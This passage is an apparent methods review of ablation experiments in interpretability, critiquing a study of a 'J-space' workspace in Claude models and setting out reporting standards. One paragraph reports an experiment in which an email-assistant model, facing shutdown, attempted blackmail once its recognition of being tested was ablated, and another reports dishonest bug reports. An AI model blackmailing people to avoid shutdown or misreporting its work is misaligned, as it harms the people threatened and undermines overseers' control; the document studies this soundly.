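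The tasks that survived also differ from the others in format. In all five, the answer was among a few options or in the passage, while the tasks that fell below Haiku 4.5 required the model to produce its own answer. The super-weight experiments showed that a model can do fairly well on multiple-choice questions even when it can no longer write properly. MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but only MMLU survived. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that recalling a single fact doesn't need the J-space, so the loss on TriviaQA is hard to explain as a loss of reasoning alone.

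The ablation might damage writing directly. Lens directions promote words that the model may say later, but the researchers spared only the most likely next tokens. When the model starts a line of a sonnet, for example, the rhyme planned for the end of that line isn't among those tokens. Removing its direction would remove part of the future text along with any reasoning behind it. Running the same ten-direction ablation on multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same questions would help separate the effect of format from the effect of reasoning.

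The mathematics result is better evidence because the problems are the same in both formats. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps lets the model keep intermediate results in the text, so it relies less on the J-space. Damage that made every word less reliable should have hurt the step-by-step solutions more, because errors build up over a longer answer, but those solutions held up better.

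This comparison doesn't completely rule out task difficulty as an explanation. Answering directly is probably harder for the intact model too, because it has to do all the steps at once, while a model that writes out its work can sometimes correct its mistakes. Damage that weakened each internal step might therefore affect direct answers first. The comparison rules out damage that mainly affects fluent writing, but not damage to calculation in general.

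### Swapping one concept for another

General damage can make a model wrong, but it is unlikely to produce the right answer to a different question. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped concepts in the J-space instead of deleting them. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" as the model processed the question about legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the unstated concept with another of the same kind. The model's top answer then fit the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. These swaps show that later layers use the concept's representation along the lens direction to work out the answer.

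The size of the change to the signal doesn't explain this result either. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for the unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space activity at its original value, the success rate fell to 6%.

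A swap can also leave other uses of the same information intact. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages written in Spanish, each with a question, and replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French" in the question. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

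The swaps are better evidence that some silent reasoning runs through the J-space than the fourteen tasks are. They don't show how much of the loss under heavy ablation comes from removing concepts and how much from damage, because a swap changes two directions and the ablation removes ten at every position. Swaps also work poorly for some concepts. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but number-word swaps failed in all 48 at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens doesn't find the directions the model uses for them.

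### Naming a concept and avoiding it

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed one concept's direction at two depths. They wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one, and measured how likely it was to answer "France".

| Direction removed | Asked to name the implied country | Asked to name another country |
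|---|---|---|
| In layers 38–54 | almost as likely to say "France" | about five times as likely to say "France" |
| In layers 75–92 | less likely to say "France" | even less likely to say "France" |

The experiment covered 63 such items with various kinds of concept. Removing the direction from early layers impaired avoiding the concept but not naming it, and removing it from later layers had the opposite effect. A difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't explain both results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the early layers use the concept to suppress the answer and that the later ones carry the intention to say it.

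The 2026 workspace study used only items on which the intact model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it. Damage that only made the answers more random should therefore have lowered the first probability as well as raising the second, but the early ablation left the first almost unchanged.

As a control, the study suppressed a different concept of the same kind by an equal amount, which had a significantly smaller effect on avoidance. Because the control also used a lens direction, it is a closer match than a random direction would be, and this experiment is among the study's best evidence for a specific loss.

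### Language about experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked three models to describe their stream of consciousness. They again removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, but only in layers 38 to 54, the first third of the workspace range. Removing more directions, or removing them from later layers, tended to make the answers incoherent.

The ablated models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but in a more mechanical and detached style. The researchers measured this by averaging three yes-or-no judgements from another language model into a score for experiential language. The score fell sharply in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Control disturbances of the same norm, at the same layers and positions, left it near normal.

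In Haiku 4.5, by contrast, the ablation damaged coherence before it changed the style. Ablation that seemed specific in the larger models was therefore over-ablation in this one. Haiku 4.5 may rely more on its ten strongest lens directions for ordinary writing, or it may be more fragile in general. The researchers leave open how the workspace changes with model size.

Choosing a dose after seeing the outputs makes the result harder to interpret, because general damage can remove a fragile ability at a dose that leaves a sturdier one intact. The researchers had a good reason to avoid doses that made the text incoherent, but coherent text at the chosen dose isn't evidence that the effect is specific.

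The equal-norm controls help because they should also have reduced experiential language if it were fragile under any disturbance of that size. However, equal norm doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance to later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the workspace layers, the next MLP amplified lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. They also used control directions from the model's activations on unrelated text and from sparse autoencoder features. These are more realistic than random directions, but they still match only the edit's size, not its effect. A stronger control would disturb other directions until the model's predictions on ordinary text changed by the same amount.

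The study used story writing to check whether the ablation damaged abilities it wasn't meant to affect. The ablation reduced the stories' experiential language but lowered their quality only slightly, as graded by Opus 4.6. The small drop in quality and the model's fluent answers make a broad loss of writing ability unlikely, but a single score for overall quality could miss smaller losses.

The ablation also made descriptions of other people's experiences read more like logs of events, for instance when the prompt was about someone waiting for bad news. Its effect therefore wasn't specific to the models' reports about themselves. One simple explanation is that removing the directions for words like "thinking" and "feeling" made such words rarer in any text. During the original answers, "thinking" was among the ten strongest lens tokens in 58% of the positions and layers checked, and "feeling"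 in 17%. The result shows that the J-space supports this kind of language, but not that the language had reported an inner state.

The researchers also reduced experiential language by removing parts of the network instead of directions. They zeroed the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that most strongly and faithfully copied J-space content between positions. This reproduced about a third of the drop in the experiential score, while zeroing equally many random heads from the same layers left the score almost unchanged. Zeroing the chosen heads also cut how often the model reported a concept planted in its activations from 54% to 9%. On ordinary text, it changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Removing the chosen heads therefore did more general harm than removing random ones, but the losses on tasks linked to the J-space were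 much larger.

### Removing chosen words

In other experiments in the study, the researchers removed directions for fixed lists of words instead of the strongest directions. In one, Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers removed 28 directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the workspace layers. The model then said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

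The researchers conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent the blackmail. Their examples support this, because the ablated model reasons coherently and treats the shutdown as real. But they don't describe a control that removes other words in this experiment, and the blackmail rate started at zero, so any change would be an increase. Removing "fake" and "simulation" might also stop the model from saying that it is in a test without removing other information that it is in one.

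In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when asked, which also made it more honest when it wasn't asked to reflect. They then removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from both the original and the trained model. Dishonesty in reports about fabricated software bugs stayed at 0.25 in the original model but rose from 0.07 to 0.22 in the trained one. On a second test, using a different list of 63 words, dishonesty rose from 0.38 to 0.48 in the original model and from 0.05 to 0.23 in the trained one.

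Running the same ablation on the original model is a useful control, but it can't rule out general damage, because damage that pulled scores towards 0.25 would also change only the trained model's score on the first test. Removing equally active but unrelated words from the trained model would help distinguish lost reasoning from general damage.

Counting directions is a poor way to measure how much an ablation removes, because projecting out a barely active direction removes almost nothing. Removing ten strong directions at each position made Haiku 4.5 incoherent, while removing 176 chosen ones left the original model's dishonesty score unchanged.

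### Outside commentary and open models

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they generally find the evidence impressive but disagree about how much of a workspace it reveals. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, accept that the ablation selectively impairs flexible reasoning and leaves most basic abilities intact.

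Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on conditioning experiments in animals. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". The number of unrelated words between them varies. Preliminary results suggest that ablating the J-space impairs the model when there is a gap but not when the two words are adjacent. A longer gap probably also makes the task harder, so this test needs the same checks for difficulty as the others.

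Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, think the study strongly supports the existence of a set of representations with a special role in report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system. They also warn that the J-space may include things that don't belong to a workspace and miss others that do. This would distort any experiment on the J-space as a whole. After the ablation, the model could still do a task because the lens missed the concepts the task needs, or fail at one because the ablation removed something unrelated to reasoning.

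They also note that the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output, so we would expect it to find influential ones. Whether or not these directions form a workspace, removing them is likely to do more harm than removing random ones. In its public summary, Anthropic goes further than the paper or these comments, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The paper reports that performance in mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

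Code released by Gurnee and colleagues has helped others begin independent work on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model for his invited commentary, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports ablations on three open models, Qwen, Ouro and Huginn. The last two are looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer after losing a single lens direction.

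| Direction removed | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept the question is about | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| An unrelated word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The answer | 53% | 19% | 0% |

These results support the claim that lens directions affect answers in models from other developers. But the control is weak because an unrelated word's direction is probably almost inactive. To show that the losses are specific to reasoning, the experiment would also need tasks that the model should still be able to do after the same ablation.

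The looped models also show how a small ablation can understate what a set of layers does. Removing one direction during Ouro's second loop changed no answers, because the later loops rebuilt what was missing. When *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* widened the ablation to ten directions, the later loops could not rebuild everything, and the second loop's contribution became visible. Gurnee and colleagues may likewise have needed a fairly large ablation to overcome self-repair in Claude, although a larger ablation is also more likely to cause general damage.

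## What should a study report about its ablations?

A reader can tell a specific loss from general damage only if the study reports measurements that distinguish the two. There seems to be no agreed standard for which measurements to report, although researchers have published advice on parts of the problem since 2023.

### Existing guidance

The best-known advice is about activation patching, which includes resample ablation. A researcher runs a network on one prompt and copies in activations from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to do this and showed that the choices matter. They altered prompts either by adding noise to the key words or by swapping in similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In a search for the MLPs that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two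 to five times as high as swapping did. In the names task, noise made a helpful head look harmful. They recommended measuring the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, and swapping words because the altered prompts are still ordinary text.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish exploratory from confirmatory experiments. Exploratory experiments patch parts one at a time to find candidates, while confirmatory ones patch many parts at once to test a hypothesis. They advise using a wider range of prompts to confirm a circuit than to find it, and they warn that the result applies only to prompts of the kind tested. The paper is mainly about designing experiments, not reporting them.

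Two position papers from 2026 argue for rules on reporting. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that the field has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. Under one of their example rules, researchers would report the type of intervention, its settings and thresholds, the datasets and the code, in a form that lets someone else recompute the statistics. They offer such rules as a starting point for discussion and warn against treating a passed checklist as proof that a study is right.

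Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want the submission checklists of large conferences to require that papers making causal claims list their assumptions (for example, that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway) and test at least one. They found no section of this kind in 30 papers, but the coders had only titles, abstracts and similar details, which can't show what the main texts contained. A smaller audit of the main texts of ten papers also found no such section, though six partly discussed their assumptions.

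Incomplete reports can leave readers unable to judge a control. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines 25 published comparisons in which researchers removed or altered meaningful content in data tables. In 18 of them, the researchers claimed that this content helped a model predict. One of those 18 had an adequate control, 11 clearly didn't, and the researchers described the control in the other six too briefly for anyone to tell. Those ablations changed a model's inputs, not its internal parts, and the sample wasn't meant to represent the whole literature.

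### Scoring circuits at every size

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Since faithfulness scores vary with the ablation method, the benchmark fixes the tasks and the inputs that supply replacement values, and it keeps one test set private. Researchers normally rank connections by importance and keep those above some threshold, but picking the threshold after seeing the results can make a circuit look better than it is. The benchmark therefore doesn't let researchers choose the circuit size.

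The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between two candidate answers, N is the intact model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means that it matches the intact model. Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to 100%, and use the resulting curve to estimate two areas:

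CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for methods that find parts which help with the task. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the whole model. If a circuit leaves out parts that oppose the right answer, f can reach 1.3, say, which improves CPR but worsens CMD.

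Some invented scores show how this limits selective reporting.

| Share of connections kept | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Someone who reported only the 20% circuits would prefer method A. If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve from 10% to 100% is 0.68 for A and 0.80 for B.

This kind of curve is also a dose curve in reverse, because testing a circuit with 10% of the connections means ablating the other 90%. But the two areas give the heaviest ablations little weight. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections account for half the weight in each score, and those with up to 10% account for a tenth. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a CMD of about 0.75, and random circuits, averaged over three seeds, scored between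 0.68 and 0.75. Researchers usually want to explain small circuits, so readers still need the curve itself. Readers also need off-target measures, because both areas concern a single task.

### What a reader needs

The last column of this table separates what published studies already report from what the failures described earlier suggest they should.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it | Basis |
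|---|---|---|
| Parts removed, and their share of the whole | Ten heads are 7% of the heads in GPT-2 small but 1% of those in Llama-3.1-8B | Published, common |
| Layers, token positions and the exact point of the edit | The same edit does different harm at different places | Layers and positions published; exact point inferred |
| Replacement value and the data behind it | A mean over the wrong texts can preserve the signal | Value published; need for the data inferred from studies that left it unclear |
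| Norm removed | Equal numbers of units can disturb a network very unequally | Published in some studies |
| The full dose curve | One dose can't reveal redundancy or the start of a breakdown | Published in some studies |
| Off-target scores at each dose | They show where general damage begins | Published by Gurnee and colleagues at three doses; otherwise mostly inferred |
| Controls, with their spread over seeds | An average can hide the rare random set that breaks the model | Published in some studies |
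| Treatment of broken outputs | Graders may misread garbled text | Published in the storytelling-feature study |
| Sample texts from each dose | A score doesn't show how the model failed | Selected examples published; random samples at each dose inferred |

For the first item, MIB offers a common unit of size, the connection. It counts a part as all of its outgoing connections, and a fraction of a part as the same fraction of those connections. For example, if a circuit includes a tenth of the neurons in a block with 50 outgoing connections, the block adds 5 to the circuit's size.

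A study should state exactly where it makes the edit, or publish its code, because "zeroing a head" can describe two different operations. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared them in GPT-2 small. The correct version zeroes the head's own output before the attention layer mixes the heads together. The other, which Huang found in existing code, zeroes a slice of the mixed result, which contains contributions from every head. On a task that required copying a repeated sequence of words, the effects of the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

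Norm and location matter together. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image models that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. For each block, they computed the change that mean ablation makes, shuffled its values among the channels (the numbers that make up the vector), and applied the shuffled change at the same place. The shuffled change has the same norm as the original but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

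In the smallest model, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes did nearly as much harm. In DeiT-Small, which has only attention blocks, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more harm than shuffled ones, so the test can detect a block's specific contribution. For a given norm, a change at one of the smallest model's attention blocks did several times as much harm as a change at one of its Mamba blocks. The Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within each stage, so the difference may be due to position. A reader who knew only the norms would wrongly expect the two changes to do equal harm.

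Kousar and Zia also removed all the blocks of one type at once. This did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the total from removing them one at a time, which is a good reason to report the whole dose curve. The dose can also vary between prompts at a single setting, as Ahmad and colleagues showed for mean ablation, so a study with matched pairs of inputs should report the spread of doses.

Control results vary too. Across ten shuffles of the same block, the gap between the most and least harmful was typically 0.17 points, half the average effect of a real ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) likewise warns against relying on unstable single estimates in circuit discovery. Huang used far more draws: 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 matched by layer. This took almost no extra computation because Huang averaged single-head effects that were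 already available. But nobody removed five heads together, so these controls can't reveal combinations whose joint removal does great harm.

An off-target score can also reveal damage only if damage can lower it. The intact GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's addition questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall, and reporting that ablation left it unchanged would have been uninformative. Its accuracy on the copying task was 99.5%, which could stay the same even if the model became less confident in the right answers. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can fall in both cases. Researchers should give the intact score beside every off-target result so that readers can spot this problem.

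### Choosing a dose

A researcher who tries many doses and reports the one with the clearest result will exaggerate the effect. Suppose an ablation has no specific effect, but the measured specificity gap varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points at each of ten doses. If the errors are independent, the largest of the ten gaps will average about 4.6 points. Choosing the dose on one dataset and measuring the effect on another removes this bias.

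In one experiment, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) compared layers on 128 questions from one test and fixed one layer for each of two token positions. It then tested those layers on 512 questions from a different test, with random changes of equal norm as controls. *PatchBench* (2026), which compares ways of steering a model's behaviour, also tunes each method's settings on validation data and then keeps them fixed.

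Huang selected heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed (rank correlation 0.974). On the test examples, removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers.

The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets had a gap at least as large. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run of 500 examples, in which the gap shrank to 0.056 and about 27% of random sets had a gap at least as large. Without that commitment, Huang could easily have tried other control tasks until one gave a convincing gap. Four of the five heads are also in the first two layers, where Bair and colleagues found most of the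 heads whose removal damages nearly everything in their models.

For the dose itself, a researcher could fix this rule before the test:

chosen dose = the highest dose at which every off-target loss, there and at all lower doses, is within its limit

The condition on lower doses matters because a measure of damage can rise and then fall as the dose increases. The researcher applies the rule to calibration data, then reports the test results for the chosen dose and the rest of the curve.

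The whole confidence interval should fall within the limit. If the limit is a loss of 2 points and the estimated loss is 1 point, with an interval from −3 to 5, the study was too small to show that the ability survived. The lack of statistical significance would look reassuring here only because the measurement was imprecise.

Any such limit is arbitrary in the sense that nothing special happens in a network when perplexity has risen by exactly 5%. In response to a similar objection about thresholds for steering, Lan and colleagues argue that guidelines should require sound minimum practices instead of exact thresholds, and that claims should carry more uncertainty when researchers can't follow those practices. This is reasonable, but researchers still need a number if they want to choose a dose in advance.

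Kousar and Zia show how to defend a margin. To test whether real and shuffled ablations did equal harm, they set a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot and before the main runs. They argued that this was smaller than the typical difference between two shuffles of the same block. Their figures don't quite support that, since a standard deviation of 0.05 points implies that two shuffles typically differ by about 0.06. But they also published the interval for the average difference in the smallest model, −0.044 to +0.016. This would fit within a margin of 0.05 points, so a reader who rejects their margin can still accept the conclusion.

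They also recognised that a fixed margin favours models in which no single block matters much, so they added a limit relative to the total damage. They set this relative limit after the first analysis, in response to reviewers, and told readers to treat it as descriptive. Being equally open about off-target limits would answer most of the objection to them. If an effect is present at the doses allowed by limits of 2%, 5% and 10%, the choice among them hardly matters, but a study should tell readers if the effect appears only under the 10% limit.

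### Testing a method where the answer is known

Researchers can also check whether an ablation gives the right answer on a system they already understand. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, did this for models that predict choices. Simulated participants repeatedly chose among options with different rewards, following a known rule, and Xie trained networks to predict their next choices. Xie then replaced each participant's past rewards with another participant's and compared the change in a network's predictions with the change in the true rule's probabilities:

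response error = average of ½ Σ |v(a) − v*(a)|

where v(a) is the change in the probability that the network gives to option a, and v*(a) is the change under the true rule. If the true probabilities of two options change by +0.4 and −0.4, and the network's by +0.1 and −0.1, the error is 0.3.

In one task, when the participants' preferences depended only on rewards, the replacement raised the true rule's prediction loss by 2.067 but a fine-tuned Llama model's by only 0.194. Llama could still predict well from past choices, which already reflected the rewards, so its small increase in loss greatly understated how much the participants cared about rewards. A model that predicts accurately can also respond incorrectly to an ablation. Llama predicted choices better than a simple learning model (a loss of 0.392 against 0.556), but its response error was higher (0.539 against 0.407). In a second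 task, Llama did better on both measures.

Xie changed the networks' inputs. Checking the ablation of internal parts requires a network whose mechanism is known. Lan and colleagues describe one source of such networks, InterpBench, which contains 86 partly synthetic transformers with planted circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for the names task and measured how well each method ranked the planted connections above the others. The table compares those results with the same methods' CMD on GPT-2 small, where the true circuit is unknown.

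| How the method scores connections | AUC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replacing each connection's signal in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Fast estimate of that effect | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Fast estimate, with means as replacement values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| More careful estimate, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Replacing each signal in turn had the best score on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also note that testing connections one at a time can miss joint effects, but the fast estimates have the same weakness and did much better. Using means did well on the planted circuit and poorly on GPT-2 small, where the scoring used values from altered prompts. So success on one known circuit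 is useful evidence about a method, but it doesn't show that the method will work on other models.

These benchmarks test whether a method finds the right parts. To test for over-ablation, a researcher could build two abilities into separate parts of a network and remove the first ability's parts at increasing doses. Any loss of the second ability would be collateral damage, and the researcher could check whether perplexity or the other off-target measures detected it. Abilities in a real network probably overlap more, so the experiment would test the measures but wouldn't show what dose is safe in other networks.

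The opposite check uses networks that lack the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on networks such as those with randomised weights, to see what results it produces when there is nothing to find. A fully random network has no abilities to lose, so resetting a single block or shuffling the training labels would be more useful for ablation.

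### A model report

The numbers in this example are invented. The researchers ask whether certain attention heads help a model answer calendar questions, such as "Which day is three days after Tuesday?"

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parts removed | Up to 32 of 1,024 heads (3.1%), ranked by effect on 500 calibration questions |
| Place | Layers 12 to 20 of 32, all token positions, before the heads are mixed |
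| Replacement value | Each head's mean over 5,000 passages of ordinary web text; zeros as a check |
| Off-target measures | Alphabet questions ("Which letter is three after F?") and perplexity on news articles |
| Dose rule, fixed in advance | Highest dose at which, there and at all lower doses, alphabet accuracy falls by at most 5 points and perplexity rises by at most 5% |
| Controls | 100 random sets for each dose, with the same number of heads from each layer |
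| Broken answers | Counted as wrong and also reported separately |
| Test data | 2,000 new calendar questions with different wording |

The rule selected 16 heads on the calibration data. The next table gives the test results. The second column shows how far the residual stream had moved by layer 20, as a share of its length. The brackets contain the middle 90% of the random sets.

| Heads removed | Change in stream | Calendar accuracy | Calendar accuracy, random heads | Alphabet accuracy | Perplexity | Broken answers |
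|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% | 88% | 84% | 8.00 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% | 88% (86–89) | 84% | 8.02 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 3% | 59% | 87% (84–89) | 83% | 8.07 | 0.6% |
| **16** | 5% | 41% | 85% (80–88) | 82% | 8.20 | 0.9% |
| 32 | 9% | 22% | 76% (62–85) | 61% | 10.90 | 7.5% |

Removing the 16 heads lowered calendar accuracy by 47 points and alphabet accuracy by 2. The 95% interval for the alphabet drop was 0.4 to 3.6 points, entirely within the limit. Removing random heads moved the stream almost as far (4.6% against 5.1%) but lowered calendar accuracy by only 3 points. As the researchers removed more random heads, alphabet questions failed first, which suggests they were the more fragile task. Calendar accuracy was still 84% after random removals that raised perplexity to 8.20.

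With zero ablation instead of mean ablation, removing 16 heads broke the alphabet limit, but removing 8 did not. Calendar accuracy with 8 heads removed was 55%, close to the 59% under mean ablation. Excluding broken answers changed the main result only from 41% to 41.4%.

The researchers published 20 randomly drawn answers for each dose. In the first answer with 16 heads ablated, the model wrote that three days after Tuesday is Thursday. In the first with 32 ablated, it wrote "the day after the day after the day". They concluded that the 16 heads contribute more to calendar questions than to alphabet questions. They drew no conclusion from the further fall to 22%, because alphabet accuracy and perplexity were also much worse by then.
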